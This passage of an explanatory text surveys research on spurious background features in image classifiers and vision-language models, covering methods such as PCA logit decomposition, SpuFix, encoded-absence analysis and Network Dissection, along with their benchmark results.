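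Neuhaus and colleagues describe two patterns of error. One is spurious class extension, in which the classifier assigns a class to images that contain only a background feature associated with it. For example, it labels feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Ordinary accuracy tests miss this error, so people may not notice it until the classifier is in use.

In the other pattern, two trained classes share a feature that is more common in one of them. Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat".

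The feeder causes both kinds of error. Parts of a hummingbird feeder look like flowers, which also appear in photographs of bees. When bees sit on a feeder, the classifiers still label the image "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of their classes.

### Splitting a logit into components

A feeder may activate many neurons at once, each of which may also respond to other things. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for combinations of neurons. For each class, they ran a separate analysis using a version of principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most.

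The data are the contributions to the class's logit. For an image $x$, the list $\psi_k(x)$ has one entry per penultimate neuron, $w_{kj}h_j$. The method averages these lists over the training images of class $k$ and subtracts the average $\bar\psi_k$ from each list. It then finds the direction along which the centred lists vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction $v_l$ is a list of numbers with length 1. The component's contribution to the logit is

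$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\big\langle v_l,\ \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big\rangle$$

The second factor is how far the image lies from the class average along the direction, and the first converts that distance into logit points. If moving along a direction raises one neuron's contribution by 3, lowers another's by 3, and leaves the rest unchanged, the entries of $v_l$ sum to zero and the logit does not change.

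The logit is then a constant plus one contribution per component:

$$f_k(x) = \Big(\sum_j \bar\psi_{kj} + b_k\Big) + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

The constant in brackets is the average logit of the class's training images. The formula is exact because it only rewrites the sum of contributions.

In an invented example, three neurons contribute to the logit for "freight car". Two respond to graffiti, one to its lettering and one to its bright paint, and each contributes 3 when graffiti is present and 0 otherwise. The third responds to the body of the wagon and contributes 5 or 7, equally often. A fifth of the training photographs show graffiti, its presence is independent of the wagon neuron's contribution, and the bias is zero. The average contributions are 0.6, 0.6 and 6, so the average logit is 7.2.

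The two graffiti neurons always change together, so PCA merges them into one direction. This direction comes first because its variance is 2.88, compared with 1 for the wagon direction. A photograph of a painted wall has contributions of 3, 3 and 0. Its graffiti component adds 4.8 to the average logit of 7.2 and its wagon component subtracts 6, which gives a logit of 6. A plain wagon with contributions of 0, 0 and 6 has the same logit, but its graffiti component is −1.2 and its wagon component is 0.

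### Drawing a component on a grey image

To find out what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues looked at the training images with the highest $\alpha_l$. They also generated a picture for it. Starting from a uniform grey image $g$, an optimiser changes the pixels to make the component's contribution as large as possible:

$$z_l = g + \underset{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq 30}{\arg\max}\ \alpha_l(g + \delta)$$

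The limit on the total change $\delta$ keeps the optimiser from exaggerating the feature. For a 224 by 224 pixel input, the usual size for a ResNet-50, the limit allows a typical change of about 0.08 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. A grey image contains no objects, so any feeder that appears in the result comes from the network and the optimisation.

This optimisation only works with an adversarially robust network. In an ordinary network, many tiny, scattered pixel changes can raise $\alpha_l$ while producing only what looks like noise. Adversarial training uses images altered slightly to mislead the network, until such changes have much less effect. The optimiser then has to produce something recognisable to raise $\alpha_l$. This training also lowers accuracy. The robust ResNet-50 in this study has an ImageNet accuracy of 57.4%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so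 its features might not be typical of the networks people use.

The network has 2,048 components per class, far too many to inspect. The researchers generated pictures for the 128 with the greatest variance and kept the ten whose pictures received the highest probability for the class. The optimiser had raised only one component of the logit and did not target the class probability. If a picture shows a feeder and no bird, but the network still assigns high confidence to "hummingbird", the feature is probably harmful.

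A machine learning researcher then inspected the ten components for each class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. A component counted as spurious if it met three conditions:

- The generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object.
- The five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$ consistently showed the same thing.
- Grad-CAM heatmaps for the component lay mostly outside the class object.

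The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked them, and the team dropped every component on which the two disagreed. This left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

### Testing the features on real photographs

The generated pictures come from a single, relatively inaccurate network, so Neuhaus and colleagues tested the features on photographs and other classifiers. They ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages by $\alpha_l$ and searched the top of the list for images without the class object. For the features illustrated in the paper, they kept only images that the robust network and three ordinary classifiers (a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) all gave the same wrong label. Even so, they found 77 such images for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car".

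Many of the "hummingbird" images showed red flowers, which suggests that the component responds to something broader than feeders, perhaps anything red and flower-like. The generated picture for this component also contains parts of red flowers. OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, so the researchers found more on Flickr.

The resulting benchmark, Spurious ImageNet, contains 75 photographs for each of 100 features, one feature per class. Two people confirmed that each photograph shows the feature but not the class object. For each class, the researchers measured how well the classifier's probability for that class separates these photographs from the class's ordinary ImageNet test images. The AUROC for this separation should be close to 1 if the classifier ignores the background. The table gives the average AUROC over the 100 classes. ImageNet-1k is the standard version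 of ImageNet, and ImageNet-21k has about 21,000 classes.

| Network | Training data | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1k | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 0.803 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 (512-pixel input) | ImageNet-1k | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 0.910 |
| EVA-G (560-pixel input) | Large mixed collection, then ImageNet-1k | 0.919 |
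| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | 0.943 |

The researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of the four classifiers mislabeled it, so every photograph misled at least one ordinary classifier. The averages therefore show how classifiers perform on difficult photographs, and are little help in estimating how often a random picture of a feeder gets the label "hummingbird".

The selection does not explain all the errors, though. The ResNet-101 was not used to filter the photographs, yet it scored lower than the ConvNeXt-B, which was (0.748 against 0.802). A second robust ResNet-50, from another research group, was not used either, and its mean AUROC was 0.651. This suggests that the first robust network scored very low more because of adversarial training, or its low accuracy, than because it was used to choose the photographs.

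Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the problem lies mainly in the training data, because features they found in one network also mislead networks with quite different designs. Transformers had no clear advantage over convolutional networks. The results for ImageNet-21k support this conclusion, because that dataset has separate classes for some of the misleading objects, including bird feeders and flags. Training on it raised the mean AUROC of ConvNeXt-L from 0.803 to 0.943, and fine-tuning on the standard 1,000 classes then lowered it to 0.910. Fine-tuning instead raised the scores of the Swin transformers, with Swin-B improving from 0.808 to 0.877.

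A classifier can have a high AUROC and still mislabel many images, because AUROC depends only on how the images rank. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-L had an AUROC of 0.93 for "quill", but it labelled more than 70% of the handwriting photographs "quill" (the paper gives both 71% and 76%). For "puck", its AUROC was 0.69 and it mislabelled all 75 photographs. The puck in a hockey photograph is often tiny or invisible. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what a puck looks like and relies on the players and the rink.

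### Removing the spurious contributions

The components also offer a way to test whether the background feature drives the label. SpuFix, a correction that needs no retraining, subtracts the positive part of each spurious component from the logit:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\ \text{spurious}} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

In the invented example, SpuFix removes the graffiti component's 4.8 points from the painted wall's "freight car" logit, lowering it from 6 to 1.2. The plain wagon keeps its logit of 6 because its graffiti component is negative. The wall's remaining 1.2 points are the average contribution of graffiti across the training images, which SpuFix doesn't remove because it is part of the constant. SpuFix therefore works best on features that appear in a small share of a class's training images.

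On the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the mean AUROC from 0.630 to 0.763 and improved 95 of the 100 classes. The gain was largest for "bookshop", whose misleading feature is a shop front. Its AUROC rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of that loss comes from test images in which cropping has removed the class object, such as a balance beam, so the original network could use only the surroundings.

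This improvement is partly circular because the researchers chose the photographs for their high values of $\alpha_l$, and SpuFix removes those values. They therefore ran a smaller check with ten new photographs for each of three features. They chose these photographs without using any network, and none contains the class object.

| Class (feature shown) | Given the class label, before → after SpuFix | Mean probability of the class, before → after |
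|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird (feeder) | 6 → 3 of 10 | 0.57 → 0.13 |
| Gondola (houses, canal) | 8 → 4 of 10 | 0.61 → 0.13 |
| Flagpole (US flag) | 7 → 0 of 10 | 0.70 → 0.05 |

The original network gave the wrong label to 21 of the 30 photographs, so it often makes this error even on images that nobody had selected for it. Removing the spurious contributions with SpuFix reduced the number to seven. SpuFix corrects every class that has marked components, but it can only lower logits, so a class can lose the label only if its own logit falls. In most of the cases, the wrong label must therefore have depended on that class's spurious contributions. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap or a high activation. In the other seven cases, the remaining support could come from components that nobody marked as spurious, or from the average contribution in the constant. The sample is small, and the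 check covers only the robust network.

SpuFix can be transferred to other classifiers without new labels. For each spurious component, the researchers find a matching direction in the other network's contributions:

$$b_l \propto \sum_{s} \alpha_l(x_s)\,\big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)$$

Here $x_s$ runs over the training images of class $k$, $\alpha_l$ comes from the robust network and $\tilde\psi_k$ is the other network's list of contributions. Images that show the feature strongly get a large positive weight, so $b_l$ points in the direction in which the other network's contributions change when the feature is present. SpuFix then removes the positive part along this direction.

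The gains were much smaller than on the robust network. Mean AUROC rose from 0.803 to 0.819 for the ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet-1k, from 0.882 to 0.907 for VOLO-D5, and from 0.919 to 0.925 for EVA-G. Accuracy hardly changed. The matched direction may capture only part of the feature in another network, or these networks may use more of the surrounding scene than the marked components cover. *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that it is less clear how well such corrections work when the object's size and position change.

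### Why a search of single neurons missed the feeder

In an earlier study, *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) also used a robust ResNet-50 and examined one neuron at a time. For each class, they averaged each penultimate-layer neuron's activation over the images that the network assigned to that class, then multiplied the average by the neuron's weight to the class. They inspected the five neurons with the highest products.

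Five paid workers judged each neuron. They saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images in which an optimiser had amplified the pattern that activated it. A neuron counted as spurious for a class if at least three workers said that the pattern belonged to the background or a separate object, and as core if at least three said it belonged to the main object. Across 232 classes, the workers marked 160 of 1,160 neurons as spurious.

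*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes, bringing the total to 630 spurious features in 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five neurons were spurious. Whether a neuron is spurious depends on the class it contributes to. One neuron, which probably responds to mountains, was spurious for "ski", "marmot" and "Alpine ibex" but core for "valley" and "volcano". The researchers also point out that a spurious feature can be good evidence. For example, the glare of a flame may hide a match, but the flame still suggests a match is present.

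Singla and Feizi's search found almost twice as many spurious features as Neuhaus and colleagues did, but it found none for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala". The larger total partly reflects weaker criteria. Singla and Feizi counted any spurious feature, harmful or not, and required only a majority vote. Neuhaus and colleagues required the feature to appear in the picture generated from a grey image, and both of their judges had to agree.

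How each method ranks its candidates helps explain the missing feeder. A feature that appears in a small share of a class's images has a low average contribution, even if it contributes a lot when present. In the freight car example, each graffiti neuron averages 0.6 points and the wagon neuron averages 6. A real network might have dozens of neurons for wheels, doors and couplings, which would fill the top five places in a ranking by average. PCA ranks by variance instead, and puts graffiti first because its contribution varies so much between photographs.

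The top neurons also tend to duplicate each other. Neuhaus and colleagues applied both methods to Singla and Feizi's network. For "badger", three of the top five neurons had exactly the same five most activating images. For "groom", four neurons responded to very similar images, but the workers marked three of them as spurious and one as core. The PCA components for "groom" responded to brides, ceilings with lights, and trees. PCA directions are at right angles to each other, so they overlap less, although the first components for "lumbermill" showed much the same logs and planks. In this network, PCA also found the feeder component that the top neurons had missed.

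The two groups also tested their features differently. Singla and Feizi added noise to the part of an image where a neuron responded, and measured how far accuracy fell. For "drake", noise on any of the spurious regions lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by more than 40 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for any of the core regions. The network clearly relies on the duck's surroundings, but the duck is still in these pictures, so the test does not show that water and reeds alone would produce the label "drake". Photographs without the class object are a direct test of this.

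Singla, Moayeri and Feizi ran the noise test on 42 models and found transformers more sensitive to spurious regions than convolutional networks, while Neuhaus and colleagues found little difference between the two. Both results could be right, because a network can need the background to recognise an object without labelling the background alone as that object. The noise tests also showed that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features, which fits the low scores of the two robust networks on Spurious ImageNet.

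### Automating the search

All these searches needed people to judge the features. More recent methods automate more of this work. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), for example, uses the boxes people had already drawn around objects in ImageNet's validation images. It treats separately the many images in which the object fills most of the frame.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to run the whole investigation. The agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes an attribute that a classifier might rely on, generates or edits images to test it, and reads the classifier's scores. Once it reaches a conclusion, a separate instance of the language model writes prompts for two new sets of images, one that should score high if the conclusion is correct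 and one that should score low. If the scores do not differ as predicted, the agent revises its hypothesis and starts again. It usually stopped after two to four rounds.

The researchers built 130 test models with 18 types of known dependency, such as a bird detector that responds fully only when the background is a beach. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from agents without the revision step. When a model's dependency was strong, a second language model judged the agent's description closer to the truth than a competitor's in about 60% of comparisons. The agent also examined two widely used vision models and found that CLIP's image encoder recognises scientists partly by a traditional laboratory and teachers partly by a classroom, and that the object detector YOLOv8 responds more strongly to pedestrians when they are at a crosswalk.

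The feeder would be difficult for this agent because either a bird or a feeder is enough for the label. Li and colleagues tested the agent on five models that needed two attributes together and five that needed either one. It found both attributes in 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second, perhaps because it stopped after finding one. All the images in its final check also contain the target object, and the test models give a low score whenever that object is absent. Like the noise tests, these experiments therefore measure reliance on an attribute but do not show whether it can trigger the label alone.

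### Vision-language models that report absent objects

Vision-language models can also make the feeder error, even though they can answer that an object is absent. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on the same 100 classes as Spurious ImageNet, among other data. GPT-4 listed things that often appear with each object, and an automatic object detector ranked images without the object by how clearly they showed each of these cues. The researchers then asked the models whether they could see the object. When they asked LLaVA, one of the models, about birds, the cue with the strongest effect was "feeder".

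The table shows how often each model wrongly answered "yes" for the ImageNet objects, averaged over the classes.

| Model | Images with the cue | Images without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 (7B) | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 18.8% | 1.9% |

For each class and model, the researchers picked the cue with the largest effect, so the gaps are larger than they would be for a typical cue. They also warn against using the figures to compare models. But the error is at least nine times as common with the cue as without it, and it still occurs in Qwen3.5, released in 2026.

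Changing the prompt did little to help. On Spurious ImageNet, three models made more errors when the prompt told them to focus on key details and avoid misleading background cues. LLaVA's rate of wrong "yes" answers rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking LLaVA to describe the image before answering lowered the rate to 5.6%, but it also reduced the share of real objects the model recognised outside their usual surroundings from 85.2% to 72.0%.

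Part of the problem arises before the language model is involved. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of the vision encoder, the part that turns the image into numbers. These classifiers also recognised objects less reliably without the usual background. The average drop was about 6 percentage points, close to that of the complete Qwen2-VL.

GPT-4 can only suggest associations that make sense in words. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, added a search that works more like the pictures drawn from grey. An image generator starts from a written prompt, and an optimiser adjusts the generator's input to minimise

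$$-\log p(\text{"yes"}) - \log(1 - p_{\text{det}})$$

where $p(\text{"yes"})$ is the probability that the vision-language model reports the object and $p_{\text{det}}$ is an object detector's confidence that it is present. The second term discourages the optimiser from simply drawing the object. The generated image then serves as a query for similar photographs in ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of images from the web. The method keeps photographs that mislead the model while the detector finds no object, and looks for more like them, so that the result is a group of similar errors and not an isolated one.

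For 380 objects and three models, the searches found about 950,000 such images in more than 19,000 groups. Some associations are easy to understand, such as water cannons taken for fireboats, but others are not. PaliGemma wrongly detected leopards in photographs of beads, and LLaVA wrongly detected dams in cartoon frogs. The researchers checked 3,800 of the images for PaliGemma and found that 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous.

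Many of the errors are specific to one model. The images misled other models between 11% and 60% of the time on average. Two versions of one model that differed only in their vision encoder had rates of 60% and 43%, while replacing a 7-billion-parameter language model with a 72-billion-parameter one changed the rate only from 19% to 18%. The errors also depend on how the question is worded. PaliGemma answered "yes" to about 72% of its own misleading images on average across 11 phrasings, but to only 31% when the question resembled one from its training.

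Augustin and colleagues also built a benchmark, DASH-B, from images that had misled two other models. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" for 76.7% of the images without the object, and PaliGemma 2 for 40.9%. Training the original PaliGemma on other misleading images, and on photographs that did contain the objects, raised its accuracy on DASH-B from 56.4% to 68.0%. Its accuracy on POPE, an older test of the same kind of error, fell from 87.2% to 86.4%.

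## Missing evidence against a class

The red tube in the picture of the birdless feeder adds 6 points to the hummingbird logit. A logit sums positive and negative contributions, so it can also be high because negative ones are missing. In the invented network from the first section, the wheel neuron has a weight of −1 to "hummingbird". If a toy car beside the feeder activated that neuron at 1, the hummingbird logit would fall from 7 to 6 and the truck logit would rise from 1.5 to 4.5. The confidence would drop from 0.992 to 0.81, so part of the original confidence depends on the absence of wheels.

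Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image $x$ lowers the neuron's activation $z_j$:

$$z_j(x \text{ with the concept}) < z_j(x \text{ without the concept})$$

By this definition, the hummingbird output neuron encodes the absence of wheels. The definition is causal, so adding wheels to a picture must reduce the neuron's activation. It isn't enough that the neuron tends to be active on pictures without wheels.

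### How a network encodes an absence

To encode the absence of a concept, a neuron needs a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and a positive activation for that input to reduce. Hesse and colleagues use the example of telling Irish setters from Sussex spaniels. Suppose a penultimate neuron computes max(0, 2*a* − 3*b*), where *a* is the activation of a red-brown fur detector and *b* is that of a spaniel snout detector. A setter with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives 2, while a spaniel with a similar coat and *b* = 1 gives 0. A red-brown fur rug also gives 2 because it has no snout, and the output layer uses that activation as evidence for "Irish setter", just as it would for a setter.

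In this example, the positive activation comes from the fur. It could instead come from the neuron's bias, as in max(0, 2 − 3*b*). The neuron would then be active on any picture without the snout, even a blank one.

Hesse and colleagues also showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a network with ten weights and no biases on 20,000 small, mostly black images. Every image contained 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue or a mixture of the two, and images of the first class also contained one green pixel. In the best of five training runs, one hidden channel responded to red and blue and the other to green. The output neuron for the second class, "no green pixel", had a positive weight from the red and blue channel and a negative weight from the green channel.

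The "no green pixel" output neuron had an average activation of 0.22 on images of its own class, and −0.11 after the researchers added a green pixel. About ten red and blue pixels produced the 0.22, so one green pixel subtracted roughly as much as fifteen of them would add. By this estimate, an image with a hundred red and blue pixels and one green pixel would still get the label "no green pixel". An all-black image also has no green pixel, but both outputs would be zero because nothing in the image produces positive activation.

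### Why heatmaps leave out absent causes

On an image without a green pixel, an ordinary heatmap for "no green pixel" highlights the red and blue pixels. The heatmap uses integrated gradients with black as the reference value, so a black pixel gets zero, whatever effect a green pixel there would have had. More generally, a heatmap divides the score among the contents of one picture, so an absent concept gets no share. Pictures that an optimiser generates to maximise a neuron's activation also don't show what would lower it, since the optimiser avoids such content.

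Hesse and colleagues adapted both methods. Non-target attribution computes the heatmap for one class on images of other classes. For example, a heatmap for "hummingbird" on a photograph of a truck could show negative values on the wheels. Visualisation by minimisation searches for the image or patch that makes a neuron's value as low as possible. It uses the value before the ReLU, which would turn every negative value into zero.

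Neuroscientists have used the same kind of search on models of biological neurons. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) found that many neurons in the macaque visual cortex are excited by one feature and suppressed by another. The researchers could reliably predict the suppressing images only for neurons that respond to most pictures to some degree, because the activity of a nearly silent neuron can't fall much further.

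Computing a heatmap for every class on every ImageNet image would take too long, so the researchers used minimisation to find the ten patches that activated each ResNet-50 channel least. They computed non-target attributions only for the images those patches came from. The average negative attribution was 178 for those images and 112 for random images. Because the figure for random images is also high, a negative area in a heatmap is weak evidence by itself. Random photographs may contain suppressing features too, and integrated gradients is noisy.

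### Suppression in ImageNet classifiers

To measure suppression in ordinary classifiers, Hesse and colleagues found the 100 validation images that most activated each channel in the last layer before the classification layers. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch, about 5% of a standard 224-by-224 input, into a random corner of each image and measured the channel's activation again. The table gives the mean activation over all channels for two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

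| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Random patches had little effect, so the patch's edges and the corner it hides cannot explain the large drops in the convolutional networks. The least activating patches of 64 by 64 pixels lowered the means below zero, to −0.38 for VGG19 and −0.09 for ResNet-50.

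The transformer's effect is smaller and harder to interpret. The patches barely changed its summary token, which normally feeds the output layer, so the researchers recorded the lowest value among the tokens for different parts of the image. That minimum can fall just because the patch's own tokens have low values, even if the tokens for the rest of the image are unaffected.

The least activating patch lowered activation significantly more than a random one in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. These high counts are partly to be expected, because the definition only requires that something lowers the neuron's value, and the researchers had searched for the patches that lower it most. They measured ResNet-50 inside its last block, before the final ReLU, but the penultimate activations come after that ReLU and may fall by less than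 the table shows.

A further test on ResNet-50 measured the effect on labels. For each correctly classified image, the researchers found the most important channel in the penultimate layer and pasted the eight patches that activated it least around the image's border. The label changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a patch that suppresses one class may also contain evidence for another. When the researchers allowed patches to lower activations but not raise them, the label changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Most of the original label changes therefore came from added evidence for other classes. Suppression alone had a small effect, which the researchers consider a conservative estimate because they chose the patches using only one channel per image.

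The suppressing concepts often came from related classes. One channel important for "Border Collie", for example, responded to features of that breed and was suppressed by features of the Leonberger, another large, long-haired dog. Hesse and colleagues suggest that suppression helps most with fine distinctions, since ruling out dogs does little to help a network recognise a car. The examples are few, and the researchers picked three of eight patches by hand to make each channel's concept clearer. The full sets of patches for two of the channels showed several different suppressing concepts.

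### Skin lesions and the missing patch

The absence of a feature can also act as a spurious feature. In ISIC, a set of photographs of skin lesions, colourful patches often appear beside benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues strengthened this link by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones. They then trained a variant of ResNet-50 in three ways.

The first was ordinary training. The second, presence debiasing, penalised any attribution to the patch in the heatmap for the correct class. All training images with a patch were benign, so this penalty affected only the benign logit. The network could still use the patch to lower the malignant logit, which helps "benign" win just as well. The third method added a penalty for this route:

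$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda\,\big(A_{\text{benign}} + A_{\text{malignant}}\big)$$

Here $A_{\text{benign}}$ and $A_{\text{malignant}}$ are the average sizes of the attribution inside the patch for the benign and malignant logits, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is a non-target attribution, because it uses the malignant logit on a benign image. The table gives the accuracy on three versions of the test images.

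| Training | Patches on benign lesions | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence debiasing | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence debiasing | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Without debiasing, the network labelled 96% of the benign lesions "malignant" when they had no patch. Removing the patch was enough to produce the wrong label, although it added no evidence of malignancy.

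With both penalties, accuracy on images without patches was 0.81, the same as for a network trained without patches. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the method removed the bias. The inverted test does not fully support this, since 0.59 is not far above chance and the network still mislabelled 57% of the malignant lesions that had a patch. They also chose the penalty's strength for the best accuracy on unbiased images, which favours their method in the comparison at 0.81. In a vision transformer, adding the absence penalty raised accuracy on the inverted test only from 0.56 to 0.60. When only half of the training images carried the bias, the gain was larger, from 0.46 to 0.64.

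All these experiments approximate the change that the definition describes, because removing a snout from a photograph means putting something else in its place, and a pasted patch changes more than one concept. To check the approximation, the researchers compared pasted patches with insertions that followed the way the data was generated. In the green-pixel network, both methods lowered the average activation from 0.22 to −0.11. In the skin-lesion network, the malignant logit fell from −0.06 to −0.73 with a controlled insertion and to −0.98 with a pasted patch. The check covers only networks whose suppressing concept was known in advance.

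The analysis also assumes that each concept corresponds to a single neuron, while real networks often spread a concept over several. The definition still works with a direction in activation space instead of a neuron, but researchers then have to find the right direction.

### What this could mean for out-of-class images

Hesse and colleagues did not test images from outside the trained classes, so what follows is an inference from their results. Training sets the negative weights to separate the trained classes from each other. A spaniel's snout counts against "Irish setter" because spaniels are one of the trained classes. Fur rugs are not a trained class, so a fur rug may have no feature that counts against "Irish setter". An unknown object with some of one class's features and none of the other classes' features would not suppress the winning neuron. It would also leave the other classes'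 logits low, which raises the softmax confidence further.

Evidence suggests that missing suppression plays a minor role in output layers. In the PASCAL experiment described earlier, Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, found that positive presence features explained nearly all the variation in the maximum logit. They also tested DICE, a method that sets 90% of the output weights to zero, including all the negative ones, and then computes an energy score. On ImageNet, DICE detected unknown classes about as well as the maximum logit with all weights in place. Its AUROCs were 0.815 and 0.733, compared with 0.818 and 0.732. On three smaller image sets, it did slightly worse. These results fit the attenuation hypothesis of Rabinowitz and colleagues, in which other classes' features have little effect on a class's score. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*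 (2018) reports that banning negative weights in the final dense layers lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 92.3% to 91.6%.

Suppression may matter more in earlier layers. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) examines images that strongly both excite and inhibit the same feature, and finds that the feature would wrongly activate on them without its negative weights.

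The PASCAL result does not rule out such an effect. A neuron that combines red-brown fur with the absence of a spaniel's snout would count as a presence feature in that experiment, because blurring the setter removes the fur and lowers the activation. The experiment would not detect the missing snout's share of the contribution. It also explains differences in the maximum logit between images, and suppression by spaniel features is normally absent for photographs of both setters and unknown objects. Because this absence hardly varies, it cannot explain those differences, even if the label depends on it.

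Missing suppression is not enough for a confident label, because something must still supply positive activation. Biases could do this for any image, but they don't usually seem to favour one class. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that as noise, rotation or a change of style made images less like the training data, networks' outputs moved towards the class frequencies in that data. For ten equally common classes, that means 0.1 per class. In the later layers, the signal from the image shrank until the biases dominated, and the biases alone produced roughly those frequencies. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial images, and the CIFAR-10 network described earlier had a mean confidence of 0.825 on smoothed noise. Still, missing suppression is most likely to matter for unknown objects that have several familiar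 features.

To find out how much missing suppression matters, researchers could take the penultimate neurons that contribute most to a confident wrong label and record separately how much the previous layer adds to each one and how much it subtracts. If only familiar features matter, unknown images with high and low logits should differ almost entirely in the amounts added. If missing suppression matters too, then among unknown images with similar amounts added, those with less subtracted should have higher logits. The researchers could then hold the added amounts fixed and subtract as much as is typical for images of a rival class. If many of the confident labels disappeared, that would show they depended on missing suppression. If few did, familiar features would be enough to explain the labels.

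## Naming what the contributing neurons detect

Splitting a logit into contributions produces a list such as "neuron 1,318 added 2.1 points, neuron 40 added 1.7 points". The list doesn't explain a wrong label until someone finds out what these neurons respond to. The neurons of the invented network came with names like "red tube" and "beak", but in a real network every name is a guess. If the "red tube" neuron really responds to anything red and shiny, the explanation of the feeder photograph identifies the right neuron, but a reader who relies on it will expect mistakes on feeders and overlook possible mistakes on red cars.

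In most of the studies described so far, people chose the names by looking at images. Other researchers have automated the naming and measured how often the names are right.

### Matching neurons to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared where each neuron was active with regions that people had outlined and labelled. They merged several annotated image sets into one, Broden, which covers more than a thousand colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Each neuron was a channel of a convolutional layer, with its own feature map.

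For each neuron, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. It enlarges the maps to the size of the images and marks the area above the threshold. The overlap with a concept is the intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L(x)|}$$

Here $M(x)$ is the active area in image $x$ and $L(x)$ is the area labelled with the concept. The neuron takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, and counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

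This threshold is low, and an IoU just above it does not show how selective a neuron is. Suppose the images consist of 200,000 patches and a neuron is active on 1,000 of them. If tubes cover 3,000 patches and 200 of those are active, the IoU is 200/3,800, or 0.053. The neuron counts as a tube detector even though 80% of its strongest activations fall on something else. A second neuron that is also active on 1,000 patches, all of them sky, has an IoU of 1,000/20,000, or 0.05, if sky covers 20,000 patches.

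Bau and colleagues paid raters to check the automatic names for neurons in a network trained to recognise scenes. The raters looked at 15 images with a neuron's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of the 256 neurons. For those 194, they accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of the human descriptions in a second round. In the first layer, where neurons respond to simple colours and textures, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names.

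Single neurons match human concepts much better than random mixtures of neurons do. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 neurons with 256 random mixtures that carry the same information, and the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Earlier research had suggested that a random mixture looks as meaningful as a single neuron, which would make it pointless to name neurons one by one.

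However, the method can only choose names from the list of concepts. For one neuron, it chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both names fit the highlighted regions, but they imply different responses to unfamiliar pictures. A neuron that detects horizontal lines should also respond to window blinds and striped shirts.

### Descriptions with more than one concept

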